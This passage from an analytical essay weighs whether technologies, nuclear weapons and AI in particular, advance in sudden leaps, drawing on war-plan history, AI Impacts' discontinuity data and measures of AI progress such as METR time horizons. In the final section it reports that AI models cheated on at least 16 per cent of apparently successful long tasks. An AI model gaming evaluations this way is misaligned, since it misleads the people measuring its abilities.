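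Part of the explanation is that the early arsenal was tiny. By AI Impacts' count, the United States had four bombs left after its 1946 tests, having built nine and exploded five. For 1948, one reader who replied to Christiano wrote that the country had fewer than a hundred bombs, and another that it had barely a dozen, most of them unusable. History News Network gives about 170 for 1949. Aircraft were scarce too. The historian David Rosenberg, in a paper published in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), counts 35 bombers modified to carry atomic weapons in the spring of 1948. Several of Christiano's readers doubted that these slow aircraft could have got past Soviet jet fighters.

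Rosenberg also describes a 1948 American plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities over thirty days, which was more bombs than either reader thought the country had. Planners predicted 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. The Soviet Union had just lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering. Such an attack would have been a catastrophe, but there was little reason to think it would end a war, and Soviet troops could have occupied Western Europe in the meantime.

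One reader replied that these numbers resulted from a choice. The United States cut back production after the war because it did not intend to use its monopoly. If it had kept its factories and air force on a war footing, a dozen working bombs aimed at capitals and the main centres of war production might have forced a surrender. The mathematician John von Neumann apparently thought the United States should use its advantage. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the American public would have accepted another war, and the killing of millions of people, against a country that had been an ally until 1945.

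American leaders also did not know how long their lead would last. According to another reader, some planners expected the Soviet Union to need ten or twenty years to build a bomb. That reader concluded that the advantage was real but that nobody could have known it was decisive. Planners who expected the monopoly to last twenty years would have had little reason to act in the first four.

The monopoly therefore counts against Christiano's estimate if the four years begin with the first test. His case is better if they begin once the leader has enough weapons and aircraft to fight a war, but the Soviet Union had its own bombs by then. One critic saw this delay as a reason to distrust the comparison with AI, because factories took years to turn the invention into an arsenal, while a company can copy software as soon as it has written it. However, the company still needs computers to run the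 copies.

Later American superiority was much greater but no more decisive. By 1961 the United States had more than 23,000 nuclear weapons, and new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range ones than Americans had feared. Rosenberg recounts that Kennedy administration officials sketched a limited surprise attack on the Soviet nuclear force. They estimated that the surviving Soviet weapons could still kill up to nine million Americans, or as many as 36 million people if the Soviet Union struck European cities. If Soviet forces were on alert, the toll in America and Western Europe would exceed 100 million. In September 1963 an Air Force general told Kennedy that even if the United States struck first, its losses would be unacceptable to political leaders. A rival with a small fraction of the American arsenal could still deter its use, so some 20,000 of the American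 weapons added very little influence.

### New bombs in old war plans

Comparing weapons by cost and yield can obscure a change in what they can do. One of Christiano's readers objected that dollars per ton makes conventional and nuclear bombing look interchangeable, even though conventional bombers needed a campaign to destroy a city and a nuclear bomber needed one mission. The reader proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target. By that standard, the atomic bomb was a great leap, and the hydrogen bomb extended it to the largest cities.

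At an American base in Okinawa in 1959, Ellsberg saw single-pilot fighter-bombers standing ready with 1.1-megaton hydrogen bombs. More than a thousand such aircraft were within range of the Soviet Union and China. Until 1961, the Strategic Air Command's planners left these aircraft out of their calculations for an all-out war because they considered them so unimportant.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warns about war plans that were not revised when hydrogen bombs arrived. He cites Ellsberg, who does make this argument. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the expected death toll under early plans was several million, perhaps as many as 15 million, and that it rose to between 150 and 300 million because hydrogen bombs had replaced atomic ones. He said hardly anyone in government was aware of this. Rosenberg's figures show the same rise.

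| Year | Planned American attack | Deaths that planners expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 133 atomic bombs on the Soviet Union | 2.7 million |
| 1955 | Soviet Union and its allies, from a stockpile of 2,280 weapons | 60 million |
| 1961 | 3,267 weapons, with more than 7,800 megatons, on the Soviet bloc and China | 285 million in the Soviet Union and China |

Hydrogen bombs caused only part of the rise in the expected toll. By 1955, when they had only just begun to enter service, the toll had already risen more than twentyfold. Much of that rise must have come from the growing number of weapons. Fusion also helped increase that number because, as Rosenberg explains, it reduced the scarce nuclear material needed for each bomb and so sped up production.

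The table also shows that expected deaths rose much less than explosive power. If every bomb in the 1948 plan had been as powerful as the largest tested by then, the total yield would have been about 6.5 megatons. The 1961 plan had about 1,200 times that yield, but its planners expected only about 105 times as many deaths. The comparison is imperfect because the later plan added China and planners left out deaths from fire, and Ellsberg thinks counting those would at least have doubled the later figure. Even so, deaths should rise more slowly than yield, because a country has only so many people and the first bombs in any plan go to the places where most of them live.

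Historians support part of Ellsberg's claim about the war plans. In 1948 the Strategic Air Command intended to hit all its targets at once, because it had few aircraft and hoped to overwhelm Soviet defences. Rosenberg finds that it kept this approach after 1955, when it had about 1,200 bombers and the original reason had largely gone. The first integrated plan for all American nuclear forces, finished in December 1960, kept it too. Ellsberg reports that the plan had essentially the same targets whether the United States struck first or retaliated. They included every large city in China, even if China had taken no part in the war. In 1961 the military chiefs estimated that about 600 million people would die, including those in neighbouring and allied countries.

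Yet planners did revise the list of targets. In 1949 they added sites whose destruction would slow a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and in 1950 they gave top priority to Soviet forces able to deliver atomic bombs. According to William Burr, who edited the National Security Archive's publication of the 1956 target study, the Strategic Air Command planned to use hydrogen bombs first, against airfields and other parts of Soviet air power, and atomic bombs in a later phase, against industry and population in cities. But Moscow and Leningrad had so many air-power targets in or near them that hydrogen bombs would probably have destroyed both cities in the first phase.

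President Eisenhower chose not to limit the scale of the nuclear war plans, Rosenberg argues, partly because he believed that a more terrible prospect would deter the Soviet Union better. Navy leaders proposed limits in 1959, arguing that the power to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Declassified documents at the National Security Archive show that the 1960 plan instead assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki, which a bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated. Eisenhower reportedly said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he had approved it.

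Aschenbrenner is therefore largely right if he means that nobody with the power to change the scale of the plans reconsidered it, though people did adjust the plans. He also overstates the power of a single hydrogen bomb when he calls it a "country-annihilating device." By the two-thirds rule, even a bomb with Bravo's yield would destroy about 120 square miles by blast, though its fallout would reach much farther. The 1961 plan could annihilate countries because it combined hydrogen bombs with thousands of aircraft and missiles, which the United States had spent more than a decade building.

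### The same energy in a power station

Nuclear power stations use the same source of energy as the atomic bomb. In an ordinary reactor, a kilogram of natural uranium yields roughly 20,000 times as much heat as a kilogram of coal. Lewis Strauss, who had supported the hydrogen bomb as a commissioner in 1949, predicted in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear stations eventually supplied about a fifth of American electricity, but the price of electricity never fell by nearly as much as energy per kilogram had risen. Christiano remarks that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major discontinuity.

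Electricity customers pay for the power station, its staff and the power lines as well as the fuel, and a nuclear station is expensive to build. If fuel makes up a third of the price, free fuel lowers the price by a third, however much energy each kilogram contains.

Weight also matters far less on land. A bomber can carry only a few tons, so a gain in energy per kilogram changes what it can destroy, but a power station can take coal by the trainload. The gain mattered much more at sea, because a submarine with a reactor can stay submerged for months, which no submarine running on diesel and batteries can do.

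## How often has technology moved far ahead of its trend in one step?

Technologies seldom leap far ahead of their trend. Katja Grace (2015) described jumps like the atomic bomb's as historical exceptions and began a list of possible cases at AI Impacts. Five years later the list included ten events that had each clearly put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that large leaps seemed more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The researchers did not examine the hydrogen bomb, so it is not among the ten.

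### Turning a leap into years

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from readers, friends and its own searches. Discover reported that it offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The researchers then looked for historical data on things that a new invention might have improved, such as the cotton one worker could clean in a day. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas. (Grace's summary gives the number as 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

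AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation with an invented example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new device now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. Five years have passed, so the device is 95 years ahead of the trend.

For a measure that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms:

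years ahead = ln(new level ÷ last level) ÷ yearly growth rate − years since the last level

The relative effectiveness of explosives rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800 to 1.85 for the best explosive of 1942, or about 0.115 per cent a year. The atomic bomb reached 4,500, which was 2,400 times the 1942 level. At the earlier growth rate, that increase would have taken about 6,800 years (ln 2,400 ÷ 0.00115). AI Impacts rounds this to 7,000 years, and still gets more than 3,000 if it leaves gunpowder out. If explosives had been improving by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the bomb would have been 3.8 million years ahead of the trend.

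The researchers judged by eye whether each trend looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and leaned towards the curve when in doubt. They measured each advance in years' worth of progress and subtracted the years since the last record, so a century's worth of progress after a century of stagnation did not count as a leap.

The researchers recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. When records are few or erratic, a new one can easily fall a century away from any line drawn through the others. Only 20 of the 88 discontinuities were robust, and these came from 15 events. Ten of those events produced robust discontinuities of more than a century.

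| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead (AI Impacts) | Years ahead if earlier growth was exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | 416 | 416 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | 200 |
| 1866 | Second working cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | 12 |
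| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 | 60 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | 100 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 | 54 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive power per unit of weight | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | 30 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | 33 |

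The last column applies the exponential formula to the project's data for every event, including the six or seven for which the researchers thought a straight line fitted better. All ten are still at least a decade ahead, but only the pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, the 1858 cable and the atomic bomb are well over a century ahead. The number of century-sized leaps therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, although the atomic bomb is one of them either way.

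The other five robust events were each between ten and a hundred years ahead of the previous trend. They were the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), some pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009).

### From a list of leaps to a frequency

On average, each trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, or about a 1 per cent chance of one in any given decade. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one. These leaps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of progress across all trends, and 38 per cent in the trends that had one.

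AI Impacts warns that these figures are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that contained leaps. A smaller bias lowers the figures, because the researchers studied some trends over only short periods and may have missed leaps outside them. The yearly rate is also hard to apply to the present. Several trends go back thousands of years with hardly any data, which lowers the average, and most of the leaps came after 1800. Leaps have not obviously become more frequent since then, and seven of the nine robust events after 1900 had happened by 1960.

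Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not chosen them with leaps in mind. He read a little about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of them big and assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests. That gives 4 in 50, which he rounded to roughly 10 per cent.

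This is probably closer to the truth than 32 per cent, but it rests on quick judgements by one person, who admits that his interest in the subject may have led him to see too many leaps. The assumption of a third is also a guess. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies on his list and found a large, robust discontinuity in three. That is consistent with a third, but the sample is far too small to confirm it. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to about 30 per cent, with a chance of perhaps 2 per cent a year if AI is a technology that leaps at all. He said he had not done this in a principled way, and that such figures might apply only while people do the research.

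The frequency of leaps also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in its 16 trends for product features, such as ship size, and 0.7 per trend in its other 22. Features are desirable but are not the whole purpose of a product. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and none of them had a large discontinuity. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, because it leapt in power per kilogram but not clearly in cost. A forecaster should therefore expect more leaps in individual AI abilities than in the overall value of AI, although six trends are a small sample.

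### New physics

Two of the ten leaps came from newly discovered physical phenomena. The atomic bomb drew on nuclear energy, and by the time physicists learned how to release it, doing so was already worth enormous sums. The other leap came from superconductivity, in which a material cooled below a certain temperature loses all electrical resistance. The first known superconductor, mercury, had to be cooled to about 4 kelvin (four degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years, researchers found materials that worked at higher temperatures, and the record rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year.

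In 1986 researchers discovered superconductivity in a ceramic at about 35 kelvin. This was only 26 years ahead of the trend, but it astonished physicists because they thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. The following year a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin, a gain of 58 kelvin that would have taken about 140 years at the old rate.

Both cases involved new physics, but the atomic bomb's leap was about fifty times as large in years of progress. New physics doesn't guarantee a leap of any particular size, and it doesn't always produce one. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years in the energy of particle accelerators.

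### Thresholds on another measure

Aircraft improved gradually from 1903, but at first they could fly only a few hundred feet. They could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly well over a thousand miles without landing. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed it in a modified bomber in 1919, after sixteen years of improvements in speed, and averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, so even with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships.

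The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when its engines stop. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, when the fastest aircraft in the transatlantic record had averaged under 300. A missile slow enough to continue the old trend could not have crossed the ocean. Someone watching rockets improve in the early 1950s could therefore have predicted the leap, though perhaps not its date.

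The telegraph had worked on land for years before a cable crossed the Atlantic in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that counting only Atlantic crossings makes a leap more likely, because it leaves out systems that could not cross the sea. The 1858 cable was also slow and soon failed. It took about sixteen hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and at that rate a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), the cable had carried only 400 messages when an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signal and destroyed the insulation.

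In all three cases the underlying technology improved more smoothly than the record. The record leapt because the new technology didn't count towards it until it could cross an ocean. AI could produce similar leaps in any job where a system is useless until it is reliable enough to work alone, even if its reliability rises smoothly.

### Decisions to build something huge

Some leaps required no discovery. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the height of the tallest known structures had risen from five metres to thirteen over some six or seven thousand years. The pyramid was 62.5 metres tall, and within about a century the Egyptians had built one of 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. The estimate that the Pyramid of Djoser was 8,500 years ahead of the trend is much less certain than the leap itself, because it rests on only a few earlier structures.

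In 1918 Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away with the Paris Gun, which fired its shells to an altitude of about 42 kilometres. The shells carried a small payload, the gun was not accurate enough to hit anything smaller than a city, and its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests engineers might have been able to build such a gun earlier but had little reason to. The George Washington Bridge almost doubled the record span in 1931. A new theory of bridge design allowed an unusually thin deck, and New York had an unusually strong need for a crossing there.

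The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship launched in 1858. It was about 22,990 tons by the measure of cargo capacity then in use, compared with 3,853 tons for the largest British warship of 1855. The ship was a commercial disaster. Its owners had expected $700,000 from its first American venture but took in $120,000.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* lacked a long record for all ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest ships as a substitute. Their capacity grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43 per cent a year. At that rate, the sixfold increase to the *Great Eastern* would have taken about 419 years. It took three, so the ship was 416 years ahead of the trend by capacity. By weight, it was 407 years ahead.

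But the size of naval ships had been growing faster and faster, and a hyperbola fits the record better than an exponential curve does. Plotted over time, 1 divided by the cube of each record tonnage falls in nearly a straight line and reaches zero, which corresponds to an infinitely large ship, in about 1869. On this trend, every possible size was due within 11 years of 1858, so no ship launched that year could have been more than 11 years ahead. For weight, the limit is 13 years.

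The leap thus shrinks from four centuries to about a decade, although the ship is the same. The hyperbola fits the earlier data better but was a terrible forecast. It implied that ships would become infinitely large in 1869, yet no ship longer than this one appeared until 1899. Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, used that delay to put the leap in length at about 40 years. His figure instead measures how long the rest of the world took to catch up, which does not require choosing a curve.

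Theories of an intelligence explosion often predict growth of this shape, so people who hold them will count few events in AI as discontinuities.

### Famous inventions without a clear leap

AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity for many inventions that changed the world, at least in the measures it tried. The number of books produced in Western Europe was about 180 years ahead of trend after the printing press arrived, but the data have only one point per century or half-century, and other points were also more than a century ahead. The change in growth rate was clearer, as the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. The price of books also fell sharply, but it had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently because paper replaced parchment.

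Sempere thinks the robustness requirement is too strict here, because it excludes leaps that probably happened but left poor records. This is a fair complaint. For the printing press, "no robust discontinuity" means that the evidence cannot show a leap, not that it shows smooth progress.

The evidence on penicillin is better. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time penicillin was introduced, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. The previous treatment already had the nickname "magic bullet". Penicillin was much less unpleasant to take, so patients were more likely to finish treatment, but it may not have been much more effective in those who did.

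Fame is evidently a weak guide to whether an invention broke a trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 moved the amount of cotton a worker could clean between 10 and 25 years ahead of its trend. Two obscure earlier machines appear to have made leaps of more than a thousand years each, but that may be only because records from the period are so poor.

### A second leap soon after the first

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a second design far outdoing a first that was already revolutionary, which is rarer than a single leap. Only 2 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had more than one large, robust discontinuity. In one, the speed of weapons across the Atlantic, 38 years passed between the flight of 1919 and the missile of 1957. In the other, the telegraph, the second leap came within a decade of the first.

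The 1858 cable raised the average speed of a short message from about 14 knots to 455, a factor of 32. The 1866 cable raised it by a larger factor, 78, to about 35,000 knots. The two cables were eight years apart, close to the seven years between Hiroshima and the first hydrogen device. But unlike the atomic bomb, which worked well from the start, the 1858 cable barely worked and failed within weeks, so the 1866 cable achieved what the earlier one had been meant to do.

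The ceramic superconductor of 1987 worked at 2.7 times the temperature of the one that had upset existing theory a year earlier. The earlier discovery was revolutionary for science but raised the temperature only modestly, and the large leap came from a closely related material. The second great Egyptian pyramid, at Meidum, was about 50% taller than Djoser's and came about 40 years later, but AI Impacts did not consider that leap robust.

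The hydrogen bomb might not qualify. The Mike test of 1952 was roughly 7 to 19 years ahead of the trend in nuclear yields since 1945, far short of a century. It would be about 400 years ahead of a trend in power per ton that runs from gunpowder to the bombs of 1945, but that trend leaves out the better atomic bombs tested between then and 1952.

A close parallel to the hydrogen bomb is thus very hard to find, even among trends picked because they looked likely to contain leaps. Faster progress after a leap is much more common. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the change and 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a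 large leap in AI would be a reason to expect unusually rapid progress afterwards, though not necessarily a second leap.

### How new technologies usually arrive

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the investigation, thought that its cases had more in common than their numbers showed. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes four regularities:

- **The first version is usually terrible.** The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first non-stop flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin could not make enough to save the first patient.
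- **Progress then speeds up.** The brightness of the best artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years.
- **Lesser-known advances often come shortly before the famous one.** Explosive flashes and new electric lamps had already made light much more intense before the laser. Steamships had cut the time of an Atlantic crossing to a quarter over roughly the century in which the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed.
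- **Experts disagree until very late.** The engineers of the 1858 cable disagreed about how signals travel through long wires, which contributed to its failure. Few of the people racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work.

Korzekwa argues that first versions are poor because inventors, trying to reach a milestone before their rivals, improve the one quality it requires and sacrifice the rest. The Atlantic fliers, for example, sacrificed other qualities for range. A crude device also leaves many easy improvements to make, which helps explain why progress then speeds up. This speedup is less consistent than the poor quality of first versions. Korzekwa's counterexample is computer chips, whose performance grew smoothly through several changes of technology.

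He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. He did not test the patterns statistically, most of his examples come from a collection of cases chosen for being abrupt, and he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong.

The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception to the rule about first versions. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Some readers of his essay thought this explanation unnecessary, because nuclear physics makes any working bomb enormously powerful. He answered that without wartime pressure the first device would probably have been just as powerful but too large and heavy to use as a weapon. He compared the bomb with the laser, whose physical advantage over earlier lights was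 at least as great. The first laser was still of little use, because its inventor could cheaply build another and did not need to get everything right at once.

The hydrogen bomb supports his answer. Mike had all the power that fusion promised but was far too heavy to be a weapon, because its designers wanted to test the principle first. Experts in 1949 were also divided, as they usually are. In both respects the hydrogen bomb was a more typical invention than the atomic bomb.

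If AI follows the same patterns, the first systems with an important new ability will be poor and will improve quickly. Korzekwa adds that a government effort costing billions could produce a first version that is already dangerous. His patterns are better evidence than the hydrogen bomb for Aschenbrenner's warning against planning only for the first version, because they draw on many technologies. They are much weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve. Transatlantic steamships took about 50 years to double their speed, even though they were improving six times as fast as sailing ships had.

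### Can a choice of measure prove anything?

Critics of this research object that a determined researcher can make any history look smooth or jagged. For the telegraph, the result depends on the measure. The speed of a short message across the Atlantic leapt 2,085 years ahead of its trend in 1858, but the amount of information people could send, multiplied by the distance it travelled, shows no discontinuity of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. Sempere found a similar problem in records for travelling round the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was 1 year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the travel time.

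One critic of Sempere's estimates called the idea of continuity almost useless for thinking about AI, arguing that with enough archives and hindsight, even the Industrial Revolution or the coronavirus pandemic can be plotted as a smooth trend. The critic proposed asking instead whether a change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it. European ships may have improved gradually, for example, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

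Sempere replied that he had not smoothed his cases this way. Wartime radar, for example, went through many versions, each somewhat better than the last, but he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective. He added that if he had been too willing to see continuity, the true share of big leaps would be higher than his 24 per cent.

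A reader of Korzekwa's essay objected more broadly that no history can contradict a pattern if it only has to fit some measure over some period. By that standard, the reader argued, a future historian could draw a smooth curve through even the most explosive AI takeoff. The reader wanted forecasters to study physical limits instead. Early measurements of atomic masses would have revealed how much energy a nuclear bomb could release, something no graph of earlier explosives would have shown. Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not a law. He said that nuclear weapons belong among the cases, and that the way they departed from the usual pattern should make people more worried about AGI.

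This reply supports using history as a starting point that other evidence can override, but it doesn't give forecasters a way to choose between measures. AI Impacts did try to pick measures that people cared about, and excluded contrived ones such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Later events can refute a forecast about AI only if the forecaster names the measure and the trend line in advance.

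Physical theory would have been a better guide to the atomic bomb than the past trend, but theory can mislead too. In 1985, both the prevailing reading of superconductivity theory and the past trend would have ruled out the 1987 leap in the temperature at which materials superconduct.

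## Has AI itself advanced in jumps or along steady trends?

Broad measures of AI ability have mostly followed steady trends that occasionally become steeper, while scores on single tests have sometimes jumped. The clearest change came in 2024 with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. None of the jumps in the broad measures comes near the century of progress that AI Impacts required for a large discontinuity.

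### Images and Go, 2012 to 2017

Many histories of modern AI begin with AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. The winning error rate had been 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 15.3 per cent. At the previous year's pace, that improvement would have taken a little over four years instead of one. AI Impacts found AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend, but warned that the trend was very short. AlexNet still transformed the field, because its result led researchers to switch to neural networks.

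The leap in the board game Go was larger. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, not from human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) rates Go programs on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning. Crazy Stone, a strong earlier program, scored about 1,930. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol scored 3,739, and the final AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185.

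Go is the closest parallel to the two bombs in AI's own history, since a program far beyond human ability came within 19 months of the first to beat a top champion. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017; "foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff), took this as evidence that a simple learning method can pass through the whole range of human skill very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, so the result is weak evidence about how many separate insights general intelligence needs. DeepMind also spent far more on computing power than the small teams behind earlier programs, which explains part of the first leap. Go therefore shows that AI can make a second leap soon after a first, at least in a game with exact rules where a program can generate unlimited practice.

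### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly do arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

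Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that language models' abilities seemed to emerge suddenly mostly because of how they were scored. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently, and its accuracy per digit rises evenly from 40 to 60 to 80 to 100 per cent, the share of answers it gets entirely right rises from 1 to 8 to 33 to 100 per cent. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models credit for partly correct answers, the sudden rise in arithmetic became a smooth one. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest.

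Test scores can be hard to predict even when the progress underlying them is smooth. Bradley, Biderman and Koyejo (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. The scoring begins with the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, which improves predictably with scale. Each later step in the scoring weakens the relationship with scale, because the result also depends on how much probability the model gives to a few specific wrong answers.

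Even when a jump is a "mirage" created by the scoring, it matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when they used a continuous score. It is safest to conclude that many sudden abilities are products of the scoring, though some probably are not.

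### The record since 2023

A single test becomes useless for tracking progress once the best models pass nearly all of it. Leading tests often reach that point within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and chooses the values that best fit the results using a formula:

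chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here, *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Easy tests rank the older models, hard tests rank the newer ones, and models tested on both link the two sets of results. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures (the capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests and the length of tasks that AI can complete), the best forecast came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models began above the line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast, so all three measures show both a jump and a change of slope.

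Results on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, followed a single straight line, although Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. Other accelerating curves fit some of the measures nearly as well. As with the *Great Eastern*, curves that fit past data about equally well give very different forecasts.

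The record of task lengths comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long skilled people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour.

METR (2026) calculated that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days by October 2026, which means horizons grow about sevenfold each year. METR's trend since 2023 is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic scale, steeper than the long-run average, although Epoch AI could divide the same record into a jump and a faster climb.

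Reanalyses support the trend's growth rate more strongly than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model improving at a steady pace would appear to jump as its time horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

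METR is also running out of hard tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks, according to an Anthropic text that 53AI republished. Metavert lists several newer models for which METR has published no horizon. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the models had cheated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's autumn review, warns that measurement is getting harder. A jump at the top of the range could now go unnoticed or look much smaller than it was.

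An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running online thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined each company's best models separately. OpenAI's slope on the capabilities index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later, though some observers credit AI agents that help Anthropic's staff write code. If nostalgebraist is right, progress sped up once at each company, and people who see two accelerations of the whole field are mistaking one cause for two.

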